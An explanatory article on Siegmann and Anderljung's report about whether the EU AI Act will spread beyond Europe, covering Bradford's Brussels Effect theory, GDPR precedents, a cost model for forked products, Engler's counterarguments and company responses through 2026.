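# The Brussels Effect and AI: Siegmann and Anderljung's Report on the Global Reach of EU Rules

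## Bradford's theory and the earlier laws behind it

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU's borders. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung asked whether this would happen with AI. They tried to work out which parts of the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, would change AI products sold outside the EU and which parts other governments would copy. Siegmann was then a predoctoral fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

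Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of the law would have a Brussels Effect. They expected large US technology companies to apply EU requirements abroad for some of the uses that the draft called high-risk, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They also expected other countries to borrow from the draft's requirements for such systems. They thought a "Washington Effect" or a "Beijing Effect" was less likely, because the US would probably not pass stricter rules than the EU and companies often already make separate products for the Chinese market. They added that if the EU's rules did spread, the quality of the drafting would matter far outside Europe.

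In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, both called for an AI equivalent of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Many people regarded the GDPR as the model of a European law with worldwide reach.

### The theory

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the theory in a 2012 law review article, *The Brussels Effect*, and expanded it into a book in 2020. The theory builds on an older idea about the United States, the "California Effect". California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules. A manufacturer that sells there must meet those rules, and may find it cheaper to build everything to the Californian standard than to run two production lines.

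Bradford applied this reasoning to the whole world and split it into two steps, which *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the article, describes. In the first, the de facto effect, companies that export to the EU adjust to its rules and then apply them to what they sell elsewhere, although no law there requires it. Because these companies have paid for the change, they have a reason to lobby their own governments for similar laws, so that domestic rivals who never sell to Europe must bear the cost too. If a government passes such laws, that is the de jure effect. Bradford thinks this second step often doesn't happen. The US kept its own rules on competition, privacy and food safety while much of global business followed the EU's.

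In Bradford's account, EU rules spread through the market. The EU neither negotiates a treaty nor threatens anyone, and the companies would often have preferred a different rule. Siegmann and Anderljung use "Brussels Effect" more broadly, for any spread of EU rules by any route, and treat it as a matter of degree. Their definition therefore includes some ordinary diplomacy and imitation, which Bradford treats separately.

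Bradford sets five conditions for the effect. The EU's market must be large enough that foreign firms would lose too much by leaving it. An EU directive on scrapped cars changed the practices of Japanese and Korean carmakers because they sold heavily in Europe, but it had little influence on US carmakers, who sold almost nothing there. The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish those who break them. It has this capacity in competition law, where it imposed record fines on Microsoft and Intel, but lacks it in corporate taxation, which the member states have kept for themselves.

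In Bradford's theory, the EU's rules must be stricter than those of other jurisdictions to spread abroad. Its corporate governance rules were not, because the US had passed the demanding Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The targets of the rules must also be inelastic, meaning that they cannot move out of the EU's reach. Shoppers stay in Europe whatever the EU decides about food safety, but traders could avoid a European tax on financial transactions by trading elsewhere.

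Even when all these conditions are met, a company might follow an EU rule in Europe and carry on as before elsewhere. The rule becomes global only under Bradford's remaining condition, that the company's production or conduct is indivisible. Sometimes the reason is legal. In 2001 the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. US authorities had cleared the deal, but the two American companies could not merge in one market and stay separate in another. Sometimes the reason is technical, as when Google found it hard to isolate the data it collected in Europe. Often, separate production is possible but expensive. American farmers can grow genetically modified crops for home and other crops for Europe, but they would have to keep the two apart from the field to the shipping container, and some have chosen to plant only EU-approved varieties.

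DVDs, by contrast, are easy to divide, because region codes let film distributors sell different versions in different places at little expense. Bradford also warns that technical indivisibility may not last, since companies have a strong incentive to invent ways of splitting their products. This is a serious qualification for software, and Siegmann and Anderljung recast the indivisibility condition as a comparison of costs. They also widen several of Bradford's other conditions.

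### The AI Act proposal

The April 2021 draft sorted AI systems into four tiers of risk. It banned a few uses, including social scoring by public authorities, harmful subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar identification in public places. The high-risk tier covered AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and machinery, and AI for listed purposes, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and border control. Before selling a high-risk system, providers had to manage risks, govern their training data, keep documentation and records, make human oversight possible, and reach adequate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They also had to complete a conformity assessment, which they could usually carry out themselves. The Commission estimated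 that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfakes, only had to be disclosed as AI, and all other systems faced no new obligations. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of global turnover, whichever was higher.

### What earlier EU laws did abroad

EU rules on chemicals spread abroad in a way that its rules on metals did not. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, applies to every company that wants to sell chemicals in Europe. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would comply, wherever it was sold. According to Bradford, Revlon and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to fit REACH, while Estée Lauder used one safety standard for 95% of its production. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the metals rules didn't spread because metal firms mostly sell within their own region, so hardly any company could extend the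 EU rules to customers elsewhere. The two industries differ in other ways too, and one pair of cases cannot isolate a cause. Still, the explanation is plausible, since a company that sells in only one region has no reason to standardise its products across regions. The same reasoning applies to the proposed AI Act, because many of its listed high-risk uses belong to governments and regional businesses.

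There is more data on privacy law, but less agreement. Siegmann and Anderljung call the GDPR's de facto effect strong. Their most concrete figure, from a 2019 senior thesis at Princeton, is that 58% of popular websites offered US users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service, known as data portability. They also report that Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, which put pressure on Australian software firms that had no European customers.

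Frankenreiter's more detailed study, *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), found a much smaller effect. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019 and compared what American services promised to users in the US and in the EU. Many services rewrote their policies when the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority adopted compliant policies for everyone. Most of those that brought their policies into line took steps to limit the reach of at least some of the changes. Google and Facebook were unusual in applying their revised policies worldwide.

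Both findings can be true, because a website can let every visitor delete and download their data and still keep the rest of the GDPR's protections for Europeans. The 58% figure covers only those two rights, so it is not the share of websites that adopted the GDPR. Some of the sites in the thesis may also have been preparing for California's privacy law, which passed in 2018 and has many similarities to the GDPR. Frankenreiter raises a further difficulty for the theory, which is that where firms did extend European protections to Americans, the cost of treating the two groups differently does not seem to have been the main reason. Firms may also extend protections to attract customers who value privacy, or to look virtuous.

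Evidence on how websites work behind the scenes supports Bradford's theory more strongly. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that they reduced their connections to outside technology providers once the GDPR applied, including sites with audiences outside the EU, which the law did not bind. The evidence on cookie banners is mixed. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* (2026) describes a study of globally popular sites in which about a quarter showed banners in every country examined and a similar share showed them nowhere. The rest showed them only in some countries, almost always Germany and Spain. The researchers call this pattern a "Brussels shield". European rules seem to have spread furthest where they affected systems shared across countries, and less far where a company could easily show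 different users different things.

Siegmann and Anderljung doubted how much they could infer about AI from the GDPR. The law covers organisations anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, a wider reach than the AI Act proposal had. It also governs data collection, an early stage of production where running one system for the EU and another for elsewhere is expensive. They concluded that these features probably account for a substantial part of the GDPR's de facto effect.

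By 2021, 145 countries had comprehensive privacy laws, but scholars disagree about who deserves credit for this de jure spread. The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation separate from the EU and with more members, produced a binding data protection treaty, Convention 108, in 1981. The treaty came fourteen years before the EU's first Data Protection Directive and helped inspire it, so some have proposed the term "Strasbourg Effect".

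A 2012 study by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf helps to separate the two. He checked 33 privacy laws from outside Europe for ten elements found in the EU directive but not in Convention 108 or the earlier OECD guidelines. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of the ten, and thirteen had at least nine. Their drafters very probably drew on the directive, or on another law based on it. The other fourteen laws may owe as much to Convention 108. Siegmann and Anderljung do not try to settle the question, but note that most commentators give the EU a significant role regardless of who came first.

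The same history shows that a powerful country can resist adopting EU-style law. The GDPR and the directive before it allowed free transfers of personal data only to places with adequate protection, and American law did not meet that standard. The US instead negotiated two special arrangements, Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, which the European Court of Justice struck down in 2015 and 2020. Even so, about 4,500 US companies had publicly signed up to the Safe Harbor principles by 2015, so there was partial compliance without a federal privacy law.

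Product safety is the nearest precedent, because the AI Act proposal would have made high-risk AI part of the same system. A manufacturer of toys or machinery must meet EU safety targets before it can attach the CE mark (for *Conformité Européenne*) and sell in Europe. Manufacturers can choose how to meet the targets, though most follow standards written by European standards bodies. Other countries copied much of this system. China introduced a similar mark, the CCC, in 2003, and New Zealand wrote the EU's marking standards into its own law. New Zealand has no safety mark of its own, and shoppers there came to see the CE mark as a sign of quality.

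However, the EU also promoted the mark abroad, wrote it into trade agreements, and signed deals under which each side accepts the other's safety checks. So although product safety is good evidence that European rules spread, it is weak evidence that the market alone spreads them. One of the de facto examples is also doubtful. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Australian wine producers who chose to meet EU export requirements, but exporters ordinarily meet the rules of the markets they sell in. This counts as a de facto effect only if the producers made the wine they sold elsewhere the same way.

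The Product Liability Directive of 1985, which governs compensation for harm from defective products, shows why counting copied laws can overstate the EU's influence. Norway, Switzerland and a few other close trading partners adopted its model alongside the EU. Australia, China, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea followed between 1992 and 2000, and Russia, Israel and Quebec used it too. Countries chose the European model partly because the American alternative was harder to understand and notorious for expensive lawsuits. Yet few people brought claims under the directive. A Commission report of 2001 mentioned barely a hundred decisions in all member states over some fifteen years, and a later evaluation found at least 798 claims between 2000 and 2016. Injured consumers mostly relied on older national law. The Commission has taken the low number of cases as a sign of success,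 but it could mean either that manufacturers were careful or that the law went unused. Siegmann and Anderljung found little evidence that companies had changed their behaviour, even inside the EU.

### Four routes into foreign law

A foreign law may resemble an EU law without the EU having caused it, since two governments may face the same problem and choose the same solution. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest checking who acted first and tracing the channel through which the EU could have influenced the other government. They describe four such channels and judge each in words, without giving probabilities.

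Siegmann and Anderljung emphasize the blueprint channel most. In this channel, a government copies an EU rule because it expects the rule to serve its own aims. This is more likely when the issue is already on that government's agenda, when the EU has moved first, and when the EU promotes its model. All three conditions seemed to hold for AI. Countries would disagree about which systems were risky, but each would need to decide what a risky system must do, and could adopt the draft's requirements. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that setting this international "gold standard" might be the AI Act's most important effect. There were early signs of such influence. The EU's ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" had influenced principles that 42 countries signed through the OECD, and a Brazilian legislator named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration for changes to a bill there.

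Siegmann and Anderljung were more guarded about the two countries with the largest AI companies. They thought China was more likely than the US to copy EU rules, because it had already borrowed from European law on chemicals, toys, competition and privacy. But by March 2022 China had adopted its own rules for recommendation algorithms, which left less to borrow, and they did not expect it to import limits on state surveillance. In the US, they expected European ideas to reach individual states first. If other countries came to require chatbots to identify themselves, the credit would belong to California, which had passed such a law in 2018.

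In the multilateral channel, EU rules spread through negotiations and international bodies, above all the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where the EU has long been influential. Siegmann and Anderljung considered this channel plausible and ranked it and the blueprint channel as the two most likely. Growing American and Chinese efforts to shape AI standards weighed against it, as did the risk of a jurisdiction with unusually strict preferences being outvoted.

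The de facto channel is Bradford's own mechanism, in which companies that already follow EU rules lobby for them at home. Siegmann and Anderljung expected AI companies to do this if a de facto effect occurred, but could not say whether it would work. They found only one clear precedent for an EU rule, and it led to an international standard rather than a foreign law. Companies subject to a European environmental management scheme joined with green groups to promote it, and in 1996 ISO adopted a standard modelled on it. American examples are more common, such as car emission rules that moved from California to the federal level. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore thought the most likely route to a federal AI law was for states to copy the EU and for companies then to ask Congress for a single rule. The heads of Apple and Alphabet had already called for federal privacy legislation after the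 GDPR, though they did so in public statements, which are much less than a lobbying campaign.

Under conditionality, the EU gives easier market access to countries whose laws match its own. Japan, for example, strengthened its privacy rules and then received a Commission decision letting personal data flow there freely. The AI Act proposal contained no comparable offer and claimed less authority over conduct abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore call this channel "currently implausible" in one passage. Elsewhere they say only that they are unsure how much it will contribute, and their summary lists trade incentives among the reasons to expect copying. The more skeptical assessment fits the proposal better, because foreign governments had nothing to gain from passing an equivalent law except smoother trade for their own companies.

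## When a company would sell one AI product everywhere

A company follows EU rules outside the EU only if it expects to gain from doing so. Siegmann and Anderljung divide this choice into two decisions. When the EU passes a strict rule, the company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it has to make a compliant version of its product. It then decides whether to sell that version everywhere or sell a non-compliant version outside the EU. If it sells the compliant version everywhere, which they call non-differentiation, the result is a de facto Brussels Effect.

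A company first decides whether to stay in the EU market, which depends on how much it earns there and how much the rule would cost it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected most large companies to stay. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at at least 15%, roughly its share of world GDP, while estimates based on AI spending and on software sales were 20% and 22%. Consumers in the EU are unlikely to move abroad to buy AI products, and the AI Act proposal also covered imports. The Commission estimated that compliance would add 6 to 10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned gave a figure of up to 17%.

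Siegmann and Anderljung compared these costs with a venture capital estimate that AI companies have profit margins of 50 to 60%. They reasoned that a 10% rise in costs could reduce those margins to 40 to 50%. This overstates the drop, because a 50% margin would fall only to 45%. They worried more about small companies, which might put off launching in Europe until they had launched elsewhere.

For a company that stays, the second decision comes down to an inequality. It sells the compliant version abroad if:

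*foreign revenue from the compliant version − variable compliance costs > foreign revenue from the non-compliant version − local compliance costs − duplication cost*

Variable compliance costs, such as the wages of staff who oversee a system, grow with the number of customers or markets. Local compliance costs are what the company spends to make a separate version meet other countries' rules. The duplication cost is the extra expense of building and maintaining two versions. The inequality leaves out the fixed costs of meeting EU rules because the company has already paid them to stay in the EU. It also assumes that a product that complies with EU law complies with every other country's law. If another country passed an incompatible rule, the company would need a second version anyway.

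Siegmann and Anderljung revise two of Bradford's conditions. They replace indivisibility with the question of whether a second version would be profitable. Bradford argues that a large EU market keeps companies from leaving. Siegmann and Anderljung add that a large market outside the EU makes a second version more attractive, because the company can spread the fixed cost of that version over more sales.

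Siegmann and Anderljung also pay more attention than Bradford does to customers outside the EU, who can usually buy a non-compliant rival product if the compliant one is worse or more expensive. This matters less when a few companies dominate the market and all make the same choice, because none of them then loses customers to the others. Google and Facebook, for example, both applied an EU code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

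### An invented example

Suppose a company could earn €100 million a year outside the EU from a non-compliant product, or €97 million from the compliant one, which foreign buyers like slightly less. Selling the compliant version abroad adds €2 million in variable compliance costs, which leaves €95 million. Selling a separate version abroad costs €0.5 million for local compliance, plus the duplication cost. These figures are made up, and the table shows how the result changes with the duplication cost and the size of the foreign market.

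| Case (€ million) | Compliant version abroad | Separate version abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication costs 0.5 | 95 | 99 |
| Duplication costs 10 | 95 | 89.5 |
| Duplication costs 10, foreign market ten times larger | 950 | 989.5 |

In the smaller market, the company sells two versions if duplication costs less than €4.5 million, and one version if it costs more. In the larger market, revenue and variable costs are ten times higher but the cost of the second version is the same, so the break-even point rises to €49.5 million.

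The last row is a problem for the report's conclusions, because the large US technology companies that Siegmann and Anderljung expected to apply EU rules abroad are also the ones that can best afford a second version. They still expected this because such companies dominate their markets and have reputations to protect. Reputation can change the result. If foreign buyers saw EU compliance as a sign of quality and the compliant product earned €102 million in the smaller market, the company would sell it everywhere even with a duplication cost of only €0.5 million, since it would make €100 million instead of €99 million.

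### Early and late forks

Software companies can often change what a product does in one place with a few lines of code, while makers of chemicals and toys need a second production process. After EU rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in its European cars and left its other cars unchanged. A company could just as easily show a notice that a chatbot is an AI only to visitors with European internet addresses. Siegmann and Anderljung call this late forking because the two versions separate near the end of the production process. They expected that telling customers apart would be cheap and that regulators would accept a good-faith effort.

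The underlying model is harder to vary between regions. A developer collects data, trains a model on it, often adapts the model to a particular use, tests it, and then offers it to customers through an app or website. If a rule requires more representative training data, a developer making a separate version for the EU has to start with different data and repeat every later step. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, and the computing power used for leading models had been doubling about every six months. Serving a finished model to one more country costs little by comparison. Splitting users between two models also leaves less user data for improving each one.

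Even so, training is a fixed cost, and $4.6 million was a small sum for a company the size of Google. The choice between one model and two therefore also depends on the cost of testing, documenting and updating both for as long as the company sells them.

Developers may be able to avoid early forking by changing a model after training. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of data, or add a filter that blocks certain outputs. If regulators accepted such changes as compliance, a developer could sell two versions of one underlying model at little extra cost. Siegmann and Anderljung regarded this as an empirical question and left it open.

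In the clearest recent cases of regional differences in AI products, companies kept a feature out of Europe altogether, so these cases don't show when a company would sell one product everywhere. Apple did not offer its new AI version of Siri on iPhones in the EU. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, attributes this to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. By October, Apple was also holding back a hardware product, according to AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Google adds three features to its AI plans* that Google blocked Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks on the web, in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK without giving a reason. A study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study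 says* (2026) points to privacy law as a cause of delay.

In the terms of the report's model, Apple and Google chose to stay out of the EU market, but only for particular products. Neither company trained a separate European model in these cases, and neither is known to have acted because of the AI Act.

### The forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about products that EU safety law already covers, above all medical devices. Much of the cost of developing a device goes into studies that show it is safe and effective, and a second version might need new studies. Manufacturers therefore tend to design one device that satisfies both EU and US regulators. The AI Act would change that device only where the Act added new requirements. They were less certain about machinery, because manufacturers who found the rules too onerous could build their next factory outside the EU.

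Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a Brussels Effect likely for some general-purpose models. The Commission's draft didn't mention such models, but EU governments were debating whether to add duties for their developers. Customers could put pressure on developers even without such duties. A company that used GPT-3 to summarise job applicants' answers would have to document how OpenAI had trained the model, and might pay extra for one that made compliance easier. But a developer could avoid these demands by forbidding high-risk uses. OpenAI's guidelines already banned using GPT-3 to help decide who qualified for credit, employment or housing.

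Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for worker management software is inconsistent. They list some of these systems among the most likely cases in their summary, but say they are unsure in the detailed discussion. Their caution seems right. Hiring software attracts bad publicity, as Amazon's CV-screening tool did when news broke that it favoured men, and this gives companies a reason to adopt strict standards everywhere. But the traits that predict a good employee may differ between regions, so a company may want separate models regardless of the law. Siegmann and Anderljung are even less confident about legal software and biometric identification, where a Brussels Effect would depend on customers treating EU compliance as a sign of trustworthiness.

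Siegmann and Anderljung expected little Brussels Effect in credit scoring, education, policing, border control or utilities. Governments often prefer local suppliers, and credit checks are mostly a national business because financial rules differ between countries. An effect could still arise if one global vendor supplied many governments.

Most of the bans seemed unlikely to change products outside Europe, since a company can obey a ban by not selling the product in Europe. The ban on manipulation was a possible exception. If regulators applied it to the systems that choose what people see on social media, companies might redesign those systems for everyone. A European ban might also damage a product's reputation elsewhere. In 2020, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM said they would not supply facial recognition to US police. This is evidence that reputation affects what companies sell, but not that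 the AI Act does, because the Commission had not yet published its draft.

The forecasts also vary by requirement, largely because of the difference between fixed and variable costs. A company writes most of its documentation once and can give it to customers anywhere. Foreign customers also benefit when a model becomes more accurate or more resistant to attacks and unfamiliar conditions, provided the changes don't make the product worse for them in other ways. A quality management system costs an estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and a company that has one can probably use it worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such requirements were reasonably likely to spread.

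Siegmann and Anderljung do not include human oversight in their list of likely requirements. A company can design the controls once, but it needs more people to use them as it gains customers. They compare this to content moderation, for which Facebook reportedly employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people.

Risk management could also indirectly affect products sold outside the EU. A company that found a fault in its European product would find it hard to tell an American court that it had no reason to suspect the same fault in its American one, so it might fix both. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate that it might instead keep the two products and their risk teams separate, so that a fault found in Europe would be weaker evidence of one in the American version.

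The data requirements could either strengthen the effect or undermine it. Changing the training data for one market splits the product early in development, which duplicates more work and so favours a single version. But the draft also told providers to take account of the "specific geographical" setting in which customers would use the system. If regulators took this to mean that systems sold in the EU must learn only from EU data, companies would need a separate European model whatever they did abroad, and selling one version everywhere would no longer save them money. A looser reading that allowed fine-tuning on European data would weaken the effect less. In an online debate in November 2022, Anderljung told EU policymakers that requiring local training data could strongly undermine the law's global reach, if that was something they wanted. The debate is recorded in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's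 *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*.

In June 2023, Siegmann and Anderljung published a short summary, *The Brussels Effect and AI*, which kept the main forecasts and noted that lawmakers had recently added requirements for general-purpose systems to the draft.

### Engler's case for a limited effect

Anderljung's opponent in that debate was Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In June 2022, two months before the report came out, Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the law would change some products worldwide but would not set a comprehensive global standard.

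Engler agreed that manufacturers of medical devices and other regulated products would often follow the new rules everywhere, because running different production lines is expensive. But he doubted that the EU would write those rules alone. European standards bodies, which would work out the details, have close ties to international ones, and foreign companies and governments would try to influence the result. In the debate, he pointed out that American device makers, whose largest export market is the EU, have succeeded there partly by meeting European standards and partly by shaping them.

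Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Engler uses "Brussels Effect" more narrowly than the report does, to mean standards that the EU sets unilaterally through the attraction of its market. Anderljung suggested in the debate that the two sides might agree on everything except how to summarise their views.

Engler's main argument is about software that makes decisions about people, such as hiring tools. He distinguishes international platforms from software built for local use. LinkedIn's algorithms for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from a network of users that crosses borders, so the company would struggle to apply EU rules to only part of it. Siegmann and Anderljung agree, but add that LinkedIn could still confine some changes to Europe, such as human oversight or a filter.

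By contrast, a developer of hiring software for individual employers may already build a new model for each job opening, using local data and following local employment law, so it can apply the EU's requirements to some models and not others at little extra cost. Engler writes that code is "far more flexible" than a conveyor belt. He thought that such a developer might keep the same performance logs everywhere, because logging costs little once the system is built, but would often decline to pay for human oversight outside the EU. This closely matches the report's distinction between fixed and variable costs. Both men said in the debate that the effect on how Uber assigns rides would depend on whether one algorithm served many countries.

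These arguments make the forecast for worker management software look weaker but leave the one for medical devices largely intact, at least under the report's broad definition. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article written soon after the EU adopted the AI Act, also argues that Bradford's theory may overestimate the Act's global impact, citing the AI market and the form of the law itself.

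Engler and Siegmann and Anderljung disagree most clearly about chatbot notices, where Engler expected the larger effect. He reasoned that adding a notice is so easy that no company would build a separate chatbot for Europeans or block them, and that most websites would show the notice to everyone. He made an exception for phone apps, which companies often already adapt to each country. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the notice would be just as easy to show only in Europe, so companies would use it worldwide only if customers elsewhere valued disclosure or resented a double standard.

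In the inequality, the compliance and duplication costs are both close to zero, so the outcome depends on how the notice affects foreign revenue. Cookie banners, the nearest precedent, favour the report's view because many popular websites show them only in some countries.

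## What companies and legislatures have done since 2022

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. Its duties were due to start in stages, with those for most high-risk systems starting on 2 August 2026. Six days before that deadline, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed them. The dates below come from the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

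| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
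| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The EU attributed the delay to its own lateness in producing the technical standards that tell providers how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

Siegmann and Anderljung's main forecasts concern the high-risk requirements, which do not yet bind anyone. Their model starts with companies building a compliant version of their products, which few have yet had to do and some may not have to do for years. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that is on the EU market before the new dates is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model. AI companies update their products often, so how much this exemption helps them will depend on which updates regulators treat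 as significant. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Omnibus could also change the AI Act's effect on medical devices, the product for which Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident of a de facto effect. The Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where existing product safety law already gives equivalent protection. If it does this for medical devices, the Act will add less to what manufacturers already do, leaving fewer new practices to spread beyond the EU. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime, but the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

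The EU has required the chatbot notice since August 2026, so researchers can test Engler's disagreement with Siegmann and Anderljung about it by opening the same chatbots inside and outside the EU and checking whether the notice appears in both places.

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, a companion to the AI Act that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, remains and applies from 9 December 2026.

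### Companies that cite the Act

The broadest data on companies' responses come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of Thomson Reuters. Its dataset combines public disclosures with companies' survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) uses the same dataset. In July 2026 the Foundation published an analysis of how 2,973 companies refer to the AI Act.

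Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation calls this Brussels Effect "not yet broad-based" but visible and significant.

The last percentage looks large because it is a share of only the companies that cited the Act. About 386 companies had a framework, about 205 of them cited the Act, and about 96 of those were based outside the EU, which is roughly 3% of the sample. About 34 of the non-EU companies (35%) were American, and just over half of these were in information technology.

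Many of the 96 probably have to obey the Act anyway. Hajdari first says they have no legal obligation to follow it, but then explains that the law covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, cites figures showing that US-developed chatbots receive more than 95% of chatbot traffic in Europe. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts the law's reach over foreign companies as one of four "Brussels effects". Obeying the Act for European customers is a de facto effect only if the company treats customers elsewhere the same way.

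A citation of the Act in a governance document doesn't show whether a company applies it outside Europe. The company might cite it because its whole product line complies, because its European subsidiary must comply, or because investors like to see the reference. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that global companies may adopt the Act as their benchmark because running separate AI governance systems for different markets may prove too complex and risky. It also notes that when earlier EU digital laws met resistance in the US, some American firms redesigned only the services they offered in Europe. The Foundation's data can't show which of these is happening with AI.

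The survey is more useful as a baseline. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not decided how the review would work. Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect human oversight requirements to spread easily. If the share of foreign companies with such a policy rises sharply after December 2027, and the policies also cover their customers outside Europe, the forecast was too cautious.

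*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that chatbot developers' privacy policies still follow the GDPR's terminology, but that only the French company Mistral explicitly refers to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence against a de facto effect. Privacy policies are a natural place to find traces of a privacy law, but a company could change how it tests or documents a model without mentioning it there.

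### Products withheld or changed in Europe

Siegmann and Anderljung expected most large companies to stay in the EU market, and the record so far supports them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* tracks 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest share of the four. The study comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung worked when the 2022 report appeared.

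GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation. The usual obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Still, in the first five months of 2026 none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

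The UK is a rough comparison because it has data protection law similar to the EU's but is outside the AI Act. GovAI thinks EU releases fared worse than UK ones because European regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, how regulators apply a rule can affect a company's decision as much as the rule's wording.

The study measures whether and when a model arrived, but not whether Europeans got the same product, so individual cases are still useful. One of the earliest involved all of the choices in the report's model, which are leaving the market, changing the product only for Europeans, and changing it worldwide. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with changes.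 New users in Italy had to confirm their age, people in the EU got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and users everywhere got a setting that kept their chats out of training. OpenAI may have added the worldwide setting partly for business customers, whom it was courting at the time and who had their own reasons to want it.

Meta first withheld AI products from Europe, then released a differentiated one. In 2024 it paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's data protection regulator objected. It then decided not to launch a new Llama model that could handle images, audio and video in Europe, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to the think tank CEPA. The AI assistant Meta launched in the EU in March 2025 was a text chatbot with fewer features than the American version.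 This is late forking, since Meta could leave out features without building a separate model for Europe.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025. It arrived some weeks later. The AI Act doesn't apply in the UK, so it cannot fully explain the delay. Constantin reported that Google also blocked Gemini Spark in the UK and Switzerland, which the Act cannot fully explain either. That list of countries fits data protection law better than the AI Act or EU competition law. A company may also treat Europe as one region when it plans a launch.

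In June 2026 Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for its decision to withhold its new Siri in the EU, claiming in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that regulators had rejected every solution it proposed for supporting rival assistants safely. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) covers the dispute, and Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, describes a Commission question-and-answer page that contradicts Apple's account. Either way, the AI Act is an unlikely cause, because Apple promised the same assistant to Europeans on its Mac computers and its headset. The Digital Markets Act's duties for operating systems cover iPhones and iPads but not those devices, while the AI Act makes no such distinction.

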